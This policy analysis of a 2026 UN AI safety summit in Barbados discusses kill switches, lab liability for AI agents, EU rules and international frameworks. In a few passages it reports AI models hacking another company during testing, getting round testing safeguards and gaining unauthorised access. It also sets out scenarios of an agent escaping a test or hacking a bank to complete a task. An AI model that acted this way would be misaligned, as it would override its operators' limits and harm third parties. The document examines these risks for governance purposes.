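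Diabetes is another good candidate, since nearly one in five Barbadian adults has it and it can cause blindness. IDx-DR, an AI system that US regulators authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the retina for damage. In a trial with 900 patients at American clinics, it detected 87 per cent of the cases that needed a specialist and correctly cleared 91 per cent of the others. If Barbadian nurses screened 1,000 patients, of whom 200 needed a specialist, the system would find 174 of those and send about 72 others for an unnecessary appointment. The island's eye doctors would see 246 people instead of 1,000, but the system would wrongly clear 26 patients, so nurses would have to repeat the test regularly. The ministry would also need to check the system's results on Barbadian patients and with the cameras its clinics own.

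## Liability and the right to cut off an AI system

As Barbados uses more AI systems, it has a greater need to know who pays when one does damage and who can stop it. At the summit, Mottley was asked whether a frontier lab should have to pay if one of its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, hacked a bank in Barbados. She was also asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the lab's models in an emergency. According to allAfrica, she answered yes to both. She called the switch "a condition of the sale", meaning that a buyer must be able to tell the seller, "that's it. No more".

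The UN recorded Mottley's conversation with Guterres on video, but the written record of this exchange is two short paragraphs that do not name the questioner or give reasons for Mottley's view that the lab should pay. According to Verum Signal's notes from the closing press conference, she described AI that can "move on its own" as a national security threat, which may be why she wanted the switch.

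Mottley's two answers fit together less well than they seem to. A condition of sale protects a buyer only from the system it bought, but the agent that hacks a bank may belong to someone who never sold anything in Barbados. If the agent attacked from a server in another country, cancelling all of the government's AI contracts would not stop it.

### Two kinds of switch

"Kill switch" can mean ending one country's access to a model or shutting the model down everywhere. A buyer could hold the first kind of switch. A worldwide shutdown requires control of every machine that runs the model, so only the developer or a government with authority over the developer can do it.

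In July 2026, some members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make the leading AI companies build a shutdown mechanism (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use it in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would also let the government restrict a model without shutting it down (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, describes both powers).

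Developers have voluntarily promised something similar, but they keep control of the shutdown mechanisms and decide when to use them. In the Paris Call, whose text appears in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they commit to mechanisms that can "shut down model operations within their control", including during training and internal use.

Mottley's reference to a sale suggests that she wanted only a national switch. A worldwide switch in Bridgetown would be hard to defend, because it would let a government answerable to 280,000 people disrupt hospitals in India. Barbados could more reasonably ask developers to promise to examine any government's emergency report within hours.

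### Cutting off a model over the internet

A frontier model usually runs in a data centre owned by its developer or a cloud company. A customer's software sends it requests over the internet, each with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer's account. A ministry can stop using the model by deleting its key, and the servers will then reject its requests.

That takes minutes and needs no special right. The contract matters for what happens around it. Without suitable terms, the ministry might owe fees for the rest of the year, lose data that it stored with the supplier, or find that a contractor's software still uses the same model under another account. A useful off switch clause would therefore require the supplier to:

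- suspend every account that serves the government within an hour of receiving notice, including accounts held by resellers;
- confirm in writing that it has done so;
- stop charging during the suspension;
- keep its records of what the system did, and return the government's data;
- restore access only when the government agrees.

None of this affects a hotel or a student who bought the service privately. To cut off the whole country, the government would need a law requiring the developer to block Barbadian customers. Developers already refuse service in some countries, using internet addresses, phone numbers and billing details to work out where people are. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the Italian data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data.

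If a developer refused, Barbados could order the island's internet providers to block the service. The simplest way is for providers to stop looking up the service's address, but users can get round this with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. Blocking the service's numerical addresses is stricter but can also block unrelated websites that share them.

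Blocking also doesn't stop indirect use. Suppose a Barbadian bank uses customer service software from a company in Miami, and that company sends the customers' questions to a frontier model in Virginia. The traffic between Miami and Virginia doesn't pass through Barbados, so no provider on the island can block it. Only the bank or its supplier can turn the model off, and somebody first has to know that the software uses it.

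National blocks can still put pressure on AI companies. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Both governments restored access within weeks, after promises of stronger safeguards. Indonesia has about a thousand times as many people as Barbados, so a Barbadian block would probably get less attention.

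### Making a lab pay for a hacked bank

The scenario in the other question to Mottley had already happened to a technology company. *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* (Sweezy, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, during OpenAI's internal testing. Banks have reason to worry too. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned the G20 in August that frontier AI could speed up cyberattacks (IBTimes UK, *FSB Chief Warns G20 That Frontier AI Could Accelerate Cyber Attacks*, 2026).

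"One of its AI agents" could describe several situations, and the lab's responsibility varies a lot between them.

| How the agent came to attack the bank | Who could have prevented it | Claim against the lab |
|---|---|---|
| It escaped from the lab's own test | The lab | Strong |
| A customer gave it a harmless task, and it hacked the bank to finish the job | The lab and the customer | Uncertain |
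| A customer told it to attack | The customer, and perhaps the lab | Weak, unless the safeguards were careless |
| A criminal ran a downloaded copy | The criminal | Very weak |

Mottley's view that the lab should be liable is easy to defend when a model escapes from a test, because the lab chose to run the test, profits from the research and can take precautions that the bank cannot. Her view is much harder to defend when a criminal deceives a well-guarded model. Few people would make a car manufacturer pay for a robbery because the robbers drove away in one of its cars, though this comparison is weaker if the lab could see the attack in its own records and did nothing.

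The bank first has to prove which system acted. Its logs might record commands arriving from a rented server in the Netherlands, but a person, an ordinary program or any of a dozen models could have sent them. The best evidence is the developer's record of requests and replies, which investigators could match against the times in the bank's logs. Developers often delete such records after about 30 days, so a bank that discovers the theft after two months may be too late. It needs a quick way to ask a foreign company to preserve evidence.

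Better identification of agents would help. A speaker quoted in an automatic United Nations transcript called for agents to have verifiable identities, a traceable record of who authorised them, auditable actions and permissions that can be revoked. Estonia is developing such a system and a pilot for its public sector. The system would work well for honest businesses, but a criminal would not register an agent. A bank could then refuse requests from any agent without an identity.

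The bank also needs a legal ground. Barbados inherited English common law, under which the obvious claim is negligence. The bank would have to show that the lab owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused the loss. The lab might reply that it could not have foreseen harm to a bank it had no dealings with. That reply has been less convincing since July, because every lab now knows that a model under test can break into another company's systems.

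The bank might also cite *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from 1868. The judges held that someone who keeps a dangerous thing on his land must pay for the damage if it escapes, even if he was careful. An AI agent that escapes from a test looks rather similar, but later judges have confined the rule to land, so a Barbadian court would have to extend it a long way.

The bank must then find a court with power over the lab. A Barbadian court can usually hear a claim about damage on the island and allow the bank to serve papers abroad. A foreign company may dispute the court's power to hear the claim or ignore the case. When Italy's regulator questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

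Finally, the bank has to collect any damages that a court in Bridgetown awards. If the lab has no assets in Barbados, the bank must ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. California law allows this, but its courts will refuse if the Barbadian court lacked jurisdiction over the lab. The law also excludes fines, so a Barbadian regulator's penalty would be even harder to collect than the bank's damages. Chinese courts enforce a foreign judgment only under a treaty or where they find reciprocity between the two countries.

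These steps multiply. Suppose the agent stole $5 million, and the bank has a 50 per cent chance of proving which system acted, a 40 per cent chance of establishing a legal ground, and a 70 per cent chance at each of the last two steps. These numbers are invented, and each assumes success at the steps before. The chance of getting paid is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.10, or one in ten.

The claim is then worth about $490,000. If bringing it costs $1 million, the bank would do better to claim on its insurance than to sue the lab. A settlement could change this, but the lab would also know the suit's odds of success.

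### What other liability rules suggest

Guterres wants AI companies to be held accountable. The day after the summit, he told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned trust because "we acted to hold their makers to account", according to Xinhua. Oil tankers are a closer comparison for Barbados, because a spill from any country's tanker can ruin an island's beach even if the island bought nothing from the tanker's owner.

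Barbados belongs to a 1992 treaty that deals with most of the bank's difficulties for victims of oil pollution. The tanker's owner must pay for damage up to a limit, with few exceptions, even if nobody proves carelessness. Owners of large tankers must carry insurance. Victims sue in the country where the damage happened, and courts in the other member countries must recognise the judgment. A similar treaty for AI might raise the chances at the last three steps to 90 per cent each. The chance of getting paid would then be about 36 per cent, making the claim worth $1.8 million, even if it were no easier to prove which system acted.

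The tanker treaty also shows the difficulty a small state would face, because the United States stayed out of it and relies on its own law. Guterres's proposed framework would not be a treaty, so it could recommend rules like these but could not require a Californian court to apply them.

The most relevant recent promise is in the Paris Call. In the text published by Government.nl, policymakers recognise that legal frameworks should clarify who is accountable for "large-scale damages", including across borders. That would help Barbados if governments acted on it, but the declaration sets no deadline and does not define "large-scale", so a $5 million theft might not count. One stated purpose is to give AI companies legal certainty, which could equally mean capping what they owe or giving victims a right to compensation.

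### What EU law allowed in late 2026

The European Union (EU) had stronger rules on suspending a model than on paying for the damage it causes. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A developer that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, less than four months before the summit.

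This works like a national switch, but on a much larger scale. The Commission can remove a model from a market of 450 million people, but not from Barbados. It holds this power by law, so it does not have to be a customer, as a government would under Mottley's condition of sale.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, about two weeks after the summit. Someone injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses.

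The directive would not help a bank, because only individuals can claim under it. They can claim for injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not for stolen money alone. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 after governments failed to agree. So even in Europe, a hacked bank would depend mostly on ordinary national law. Barbados could still copy the rules on disclosure and presumptions, which would help claimants because the lab holds most of the evidence.

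### Where an off switch does not help

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy, so nobody can switch all the copies off. The developers' promise in Paris covers only operations within their control, and the declaration acknowledges the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's safeguards. Mottley warned at the summit that "the horse has already bolted from the stables". She was probably speaking about AI in general, but the phrase also fits published weights.

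Downloadable weights, however, give a government the best way to shut off an AI system that it uses itself. If Barbados runs a model on a server in Bridgetown, a technician can unplug it without asking anyone. But Barbados has to find its own technician, and it may have no supplier to sue.

An off switch also does little to stop an attacker abroad, who can use an American model even if nobody in Barbados has an account with the developer. In that case, Barbados needs the developer to close the attacker's account quickly far more than it needs a condition of sale.

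When public services depend on an AI system, the government may be afraid to switch it off. Suppose the treasury uses an AI agent to check and send pension payments, and receives a warning that someone has tampered with it. Leaving a corrupted agent running would cost $5 million. If clerks have practised doing the work by hand, switching the agent off for three days costs $200,000, and the government should do so whenever the chance that the warning is true exceeds 4 per cent. If nobody remembers the old procedure and the interruption costs $1 million, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. A contract can give the treasury the right to disconnect the agent, but training clerks to take over makes a minister more willing to use that right.

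A partial shutdown is often better than a full one. The treasury could first remove the agent's permission to send money but let it keep flagging suspicious payments for a person to check. Several banks and ministries may also use the same model, so cutting off one supplier could interrupt all its customers at once. Bailey warned about this kind of shared dependence on technology providers. Barbados's financial regulators could start by listing which bank depends on which model, since nobody can judge the effects of cutting off a model without that list.

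### A market too small to bargain alone

A supplier might refuse Mottley's terms. If 30,000 Barbadians each paid $20 a month for a chatbot, the developer would earn $7.2 million a year. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue would be getting about 0.02 per cent of it from Barbados, and might decide that unusual conditions are not worth a few weeks of a lawyer's time.

The right to cut off an AI system should still be fairly easy to get, because it costs the supplier little. Many cloud customers can already end their contracts at short notice. Getting a supplier to accept more liability would be harder. Standard contracts for business software often limit what the supplier owes to about a year's fees. Under that limit, a ministry that pays $100,000 a year and loses $5 million would recover 2 per cent of its loss. A developer could afford to raise the limit for Barbados, but it would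 worry that every other customer would ask for the same.

Buying jointly through CARICOM would help somewhat. Excluding Haiti, which is much poorer, the community has about seven million people. If they subscribed at the rate imagined for Barbados, the developer would earn about $180 million a year, only 0.6 per cent of its revenue. That estimate is probably too high, since most of these countries are poorer than Barbados, but the sum is enough to get a response from the company's sales managers.

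Several smaller eastern Caribbean countries have bought medicines together since the 1980s and have reported savings of more than a third on common products. Buying AI together would be harder, because governments want different things from it and have different laws. Joint buying also works only if members stay in the group, and a supplier could break it up by offering Jamaica a discount to sign alone.

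Shared contract terms would require less agreement among governments. CARICOM's planned AI commission could publish a standard off-switch clause, and each government could adopt it as it renewed its contracts. The EU has already published model clauses for public purchases of AI, which Caribbean lawyers could adapt for free. The terms should send disputes to arbitration, a private hearing with a binding result, because more than 170 countries, including Barbados, the United States and China, have joined a convention on enforcing arbitration decisions. That avoids much of the trouble with foreign courts, but only for customers with a contract, so it would not help a bank that never dealt with the lab.

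Someone also has to check that suppliers comply. In February, Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, described a planned AI safety network for South-East Asia and stressed the need for agencies that can enforce rules and for lasting regional institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. CARICOM's commission will only advise, so enforcement would fall to national regulators who already have too few specialists.

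In his video message to the summit, Macron argued that AI companies should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles to get access to markets. This could help small states a lot if the EU went first. A developer might ignore Barbados if the island acted alone, but one that had already accepted the principles to sell in Germany would lose nothing by accepting them in Barbados.

The principles may be too loose to serve as an entry requirement. The Paris Call contains no shared limits on risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), so governments could check little beyond whether a company had signed. Google and Meta had not signed the day after the announcement. If governments had applied Macron's condition strictly to whole companies, Barbadians might have lost Google's search engine and WhatsApp. A condition on particular products, such as a duty to report serious incidents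 before selling to banks, would be easier to check and less disruptive to enforce.

### Has power moved to the companies?

In Bridgetown, Guterres said AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from governments to a few companies and individuals. His description fits the bank example well, because the lab would decide how to test the agent, hold most of the evidence and, if it had no assets in Barbados, have a good chance of never paying damages. The superlative is doubtful, though. Nobody can measure such a transfer, and the East India Company once ruled much of India with its own army.

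It fits large states less well. Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia got AI companies to make changes by cutting off their products or threatening to. The US government temporarily restricted access to advanced models in 2026. Power seems to be moving from most governments to companies and to the few governments that can give those companies orders.

Mottley answered that only governments willing to regulate and legislate can rein in this concentration of power. She is right that voluntary promises will not get a bank its money back. But willingness is not enough. Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Barbados is far more exposed to American pressure than Canada. Guterres seemed to have a similar problem in mind at the press conference. When a reporter asked about enforceable AI rules for small states, he blamed the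 collapse of COP31 on the fossil fuel industry's pressure on governments. Verum Signal rated this claim plausible but noted that it was his own reading of why countries held out.

Barbados could most easily regulate local buyers of AI systems. The central bank could forbid banks to connect an AI agent to customers' accounts unless the supplier kept its records for a year, carried insurance and named a representative in Bridgetown to receive legal papers. Banks licensed in Barbados would have to obey this rule, even though a developer in San Francisco could ignore it. The rule would cover only the agents that banks choose to use. If an agent attacked from outside, Barbados would still depend on the laws of the country where its developer is based.

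## What the summit produced and how it was received

The Bridgetown summit produced a Call to Action, a request from Guterres to the UN's member states and several proposals from participants. None of these binds a government or a company. The organisers had also expected pledges, according to Global Issues, but no new pledge by a named government, company or foundation is known.

| Result | Who is behind it | Status |
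|---|---|---|
| Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity | The summit as a whole, with no known list of endorsers | An appeal that states did not negotiate |
| Talks on an AI risk management framework | Guterres | A request that member states can ignore |
| An initiative to keep frontier models under human control | Participants, according to Mottley | An account of what they wanted |
| Regional GPU pools | Participants | A proposal with no known sponsor |

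The closest the summit came to a pledge was Macron's announcement that more leaders had signed the Paris Call, a commitment France had organised two weeks earlier.

### The Call to Action

The full text of the Call to Action has not been found, so this account relies on Xinhua's dispatch in English, 谭's in Chinese and the UN News report in allAfrica. The only request that the two dispatches attribute to the document is that governments, the private sector, financial institutions and foundations invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Both dispatches come from Xinhua, so they do not independently confirm each other.

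As summarised, the request has no sum, date or recipient, unlike many of Mottley's climate proposals. Nobody will be able to check whether a foundation has complied with a request to invest "more". The full text may be more precise.

Financial institutions may be the most useful to Barbados of the four audiences. The Caribbean Development Bank has its headquarters on the island. As a shareholder, Barbados could propose a loan programme for training AI testers or collecting local-language data.

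Other requests at the summit included common testing methods, evaluation in local languages and payment by labs for the harm their agents do. The reports do not attribute these requests to the Call to Action, but it may cover them.

Countries need tests both before and after a model's release. Testing before release can show that a model is good at planning cyberattacks while the developer can still hold it back, and testing after release can show how the model performs in a Barbadian clinic. Clinics have to repeat their tests because a supplier may replace the model without changing the product's name. If a health ministry tests a chatbot in January and the supplier updates it every three months, the result is at least three versions out of date by December. A purchase contract could require the supplier to announce each change so that nurses can repeat the test.

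### The proposed risk management framework

Guterres told reporters at the close that governments are too often "playing catch-up" and need "a common foundation for AI safety". The framework he proposed has six elements, according to allAfrica:

- safety measures that countries share;
- similar methods of testing;
- clear standards and safeguards;
- a minimum of transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of the most advanced models;
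- help for countries that could not otherwise apply the framework.

No draft is known, so it is unclear what most of these would require. The case for similar methods of testing is easy to illustrate. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult hacking task in 10 per cent of its attempts. A government that allows one attempt at each task will record a success rate of about 10 per cent. A government that allows ten attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will record

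1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65 per cent.

The same model then looks fairly harmless in one country and dangerous in the other. A common rule on the number of attempts would remove the difference, and each government could still decide how much risk to accept.

Gill described the framework as neither a treaty nor regulation, which seems to conflict with transparency "requirements" and "oversight". The most likely explanation is that the UN would publish the framework and each government would decide which parts to make compulsory. A voluntary framework can gain legal force this way. The US standards agency, NIST, published a voluntary AI risk management framework in 2023, and a Texas law passed in 2025 gives some protection to companies that follow NIST's guidance or another recognised framework.

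A standard can also hurt a country without being a treaty, as Barbados has experienced. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, issues recommendations for combating money laundering. Although Barbados is not a member, the task force kept it on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring from February 2020 to February 2024. Foreign banks tend to be more cautious with customers from listed countries.

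Guterres described oversight of advanced models, which would affect developers first. But if the overseers later assessed governments too, countries with few specialists would probably get the worst marks. Barbados therefore has good reason to insist on the promised help as well as on rules for developers. The help also most clearly needs new money, and Guterres's proposed Global Fund has none.

### A call for talks or for a finished framework

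Reports differ on what Guterres asked for. allAfrica quotes him as calling on member states to "begin discussions" on the framework. Xinhua reports that he urged them to develop it within a year and set up independent oversight, and Euronews also reports that deadline.

He may well have said both, since governments that want a framework by November 2027 have to start talking soon. But one meeting in New York would satisfy a call to begin discussions, while developing a framework within a year requires governments to agree on its contents.

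Earlier UN work on AI suggests that a year is enough for a short text but probably not for a detailed one. Guterres proposed the Global Digital Compact in September 2021, and member states adopted it three years later. They then took eleven months to agree on the resolution that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which dealt mainly with how the two bodies would work. The Dialogue first met almost a year after that. A common testing method would also have to satisfy engineers, and it might be out of date by the time diplomats approved it. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on principles within the year and leaving the methods to a technical group that can revise them.

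### The Norway–Finland call

Støre and Stubb issued their appeal on 21 September, two months before the summit. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It contains three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
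- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The request for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, which makes "mandatory" weaker than it sounds. A company can require its own staff to carry out tests and later change the rule. Only legislation would prevent that, and the signatories did not promise any.

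The international institution is the most ambitious idea in the appeal. For example, governments might agree that a model crosses a threshold if it can carry out a cyberattack on a bank without human help. If a developer's tests showed that a model could do this, the institution would call states together to decide what to do. It would need someone to run or check the tests, and a rule for what happens while the states deliberate. The appeal specifies neither and asks governments only to "explore" the idea.

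The published list of signatories has the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. She may have counted Finland twice, since both its president and its prime minister signed, or another country may have joined overnight. According to Gill, the total reached 32 states by 20 November. Some early signatories were from outside Europe, including the leaders of Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, but none were from the Caribbean.

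Gill cited the appeal before the summit as evidence of momentum, but its influence on the discussions is hard to establish. The international initiative that Mottley said participants wanted closely resembles the appeal, but Xinhua did not name the initiative.

### The Paris Call

Macron's declaration came out of a meeting at his official residence on 9 November, which about 50 people joined by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Norwegian and Finnish appeal as part of its groundwork. The main difference between the two is that companies signed the Paris Call too.

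The signatories committed to a common way of evaluating frontier models, to accountability based on each party's role, and to sharing information about incidents. Policymakers promised whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic risks. For Barbados, the most useful promise may be to publish evaluation results in a standard format and create a public repository. The repository could include methods for stress-testing a model, which a ministry could adapt instead of paying to develop its own.

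The declaration's wording gives companies a lot of freedom. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. A company could cite any of these qualifications to refuse a test it objects to. The declaration includes no penalties, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it "lacks teeth", Stanciuc reported.

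The number of signatories changed several times in two weeks.

| Date of the count | Reported by | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Stanciuc | 6 | 10 |
| 10 November | Government.nl | 9 | 9 |
| 20 November | Gill, in Global Issues | 17 | 10 |
| 23 November | Macron, in allAfrica | 18 | 11 |

The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to Stanciuc's six countries but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The organisers were probably still collecting signatures. One more government and one more company may have signed over the weekend before the summit, which would explain the difference between Gill's and Macron's figures. The two men may also have counted differently, because Gill spoke of states and Macron of heads of state and government, and a country with both a president and a prime minister can have two signatories.

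### Whether Barbados signed

Barbados is not on the list of states supporting the Norwegian and Finnish appeal that the President of Finland published in September, or on the Dutch government's November list of Paris Call signatories. Twelve more states had joined the appeal by 20 November, and eight more had joined the Paris Call. Their names are not known, so Barbados could have signed either or both. No coverage of the summit suggests that it did, although UN News would have had an obvious reason to mention the co-host's signature.

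Being small or poor did not stop countries from signing. Iceland, with about 400,000 people, signed the appeal in September, and Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, signed the Paris Call. If Mottley did stay out, one guess is that she wanted to avoid favouring one group of governments while hosting a UN summit. Another is that she thought the texts offered small states too little.

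Signing would require almost nothing of Barbados, since it has no frontier developer to restrain. Barbados would also gain little legally. The practical advantage would be a better claim to take part if the signatories begin to write common tests.

### How governments and commentators responded

Finland's government gave the most favourable response on record. Its transport and communications ministry described the main message as human-centric, well-governed AI with benefits that countries share more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. This is milder than Guterres's message that models must not develop faster than people's capacity to control their safety, because a government can support well-governed AI without accepting any limit on how fast it develops.

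The Finnish minister Lulu Ranne thought the summit had heeded the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, and that view is mostly fair. The framework Guterres proposed includes independent evaluation, common standards and help for countries with less capacity, all of which are in the appeal. He also asked for credible oversight, but the published accounts do not say he endorsed a new international institution. Finland has an interest in claiming success for the appeal because its president launched it.

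Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has warned about the technology's dangers, is not known to have commented on the Bridgetown summit's Call to Action. His safety organisation, LawZero, did support the Paris Call, Stanciuc reported.

In Barbados, Robert Chase cautiously welcomed the discussion in his column for Barbados Today. On whether people should worry about a future like the *Terminator* films, in which a military AI turns on humanity, he answered "Maybe". He wrote that he pays attention when developers say their own systems need safeguards, but that his thoughts were "closer to home". The column appeared on 24 November but describes the summit as still to come, so it does not assess the results. One columnist's view is also poor evidence of public opinion on the island.

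Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have responded officially. China's state news agency reported Guterres's proposal prominently and without criticism, which suggests that Beijing did not mind the publicity, but the coverage does not commit China to the framework. The United States did not sign the declaration, but it had been willing to discuss frontier AI with other countries two weeks before Bridgetown, when its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions in Paris.

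Companies have said little publicly about the Bridgetown results. Brad Smith's video message was part of the summit rather than a response to its conclusions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already signed the Paris Call, so they might find it hard, in principle, to object to similar requests from Guterres.

### Can it work without the United States and China?

The most obvious objection to the Bridgetown proposals is that the companies with the most capable models are mainly in the United States and China. If neither government accepts the framework, dozens of other governments could agree on safeguards without changing how any frontier model is trained.

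A good deal of evidence supports the objection. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. China has been friendlier to international institutions and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, but supporting such an organisation is easier than letting foreign evaluators inspect a Chinese model.

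The objection is stronger for some of the six elements than for others. Countries don't need permission from either power to train testers, agree on terms, compare results in local languages, or require their own hospitals and banks to report incidents. But independent evaluation before a model's release requires the developer to provide access, and only the developer's home government can easily compel it to.

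American companies can also agree to something that their government has not signed, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did in Paris. Chinese developers are a bigger gap, since none is on the published lists. Google and Meta are also missing, although they could join without waiting for the US government.

Safeguards at some companies may reduce the total risk even if others refuse. Suppose five labs each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious incident in a year, independently of each other. The chance of at least one incident is

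1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

If three labs accept safeguards that halve their risk, it falls to

1 − 0.99³ × 0.98² ≈ 6.8 per cent.

But the two other labs might take more risks to overtake their slower competitors. If each lab's chance rose to 3.5 per cent, the total would return to about 9.6 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show that the case for a partial agreement depends heavily on how outsiders react. Safeguards that take little time, such as reporting incidents, are less likely to provoke a race than long delays before release.

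The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a useful precedent for starting with a wider group. In 1997, 122 countries signed it without the United States, China or Russia. It helped make landmines disreputable, and the trade in them shrank even though large producers did not join. But landmines were less valuable than frontier AI, and the treaty has since weakened. Finland, one of the two sponsors of the appeal on frontier models, left the treaty in January 2026 because it feared Russia, which had never joined.

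The United States, a major producer of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was among the first to sign the 1987 ozone treaty, while China joined in 1991. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and a fund helped poorer members switch to substitutes. Macron's idea of making market access depend on the Paris Call's principles resembles the trade restrictions, and Guterres's Global Fund resembles the payments. The Bridgetown participants have neither yet, and the ozone treaty also had American support from the start.

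Starting with a wider group is therefore worthwhile for local testing, shared incident reports and help for countries with few specialists. It is much less promising as a way to control the training of frontier models, which requires either at least one of the two powers or enough buyers acting together that companies would rather accept the delay than lose the market.

### Follow-up to early December

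Guterres took the proposal to the Security Council on 24 November, in a debate about conflict and technological change. Xinhua reported that he asked governments to work towards a multilateral risk framework with independent oversight, and argued that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities have the greatest responsibility. Its report does not mention the one-year deadline.

Much of the speech was about military and political dangers that the Bridgetown organisers had left off the programme. Guterres warned against connecting AI to the systems that control nuclear weapons, because only humans should decide whether to use them. He said that false information spread with AI makes peace harder to negotiate, since the parties cannot agree on what is real. He also warned of an uncontrolled race, which he blamed on commercial interests and rivalry between states.

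The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. Xinhua reported no decision on AI from the debate. By early December, with Guterres about to leave office, no government was known to have drafted a resolution on the framework or offered to lead the talks.

The Global Dialogue's 2027 session in New York is the most natural place for the discussions he requested. After the Paris meeting, however, Britain said it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). One advantage of the G20 is that it includes both the United States and China. But no small island developing state is a member, so Barbados would need an invitation or a member willing to raise its requests. Britain and Canada are plausible choices, since both signed the Paris Call and have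 close ties with the Caribbean.
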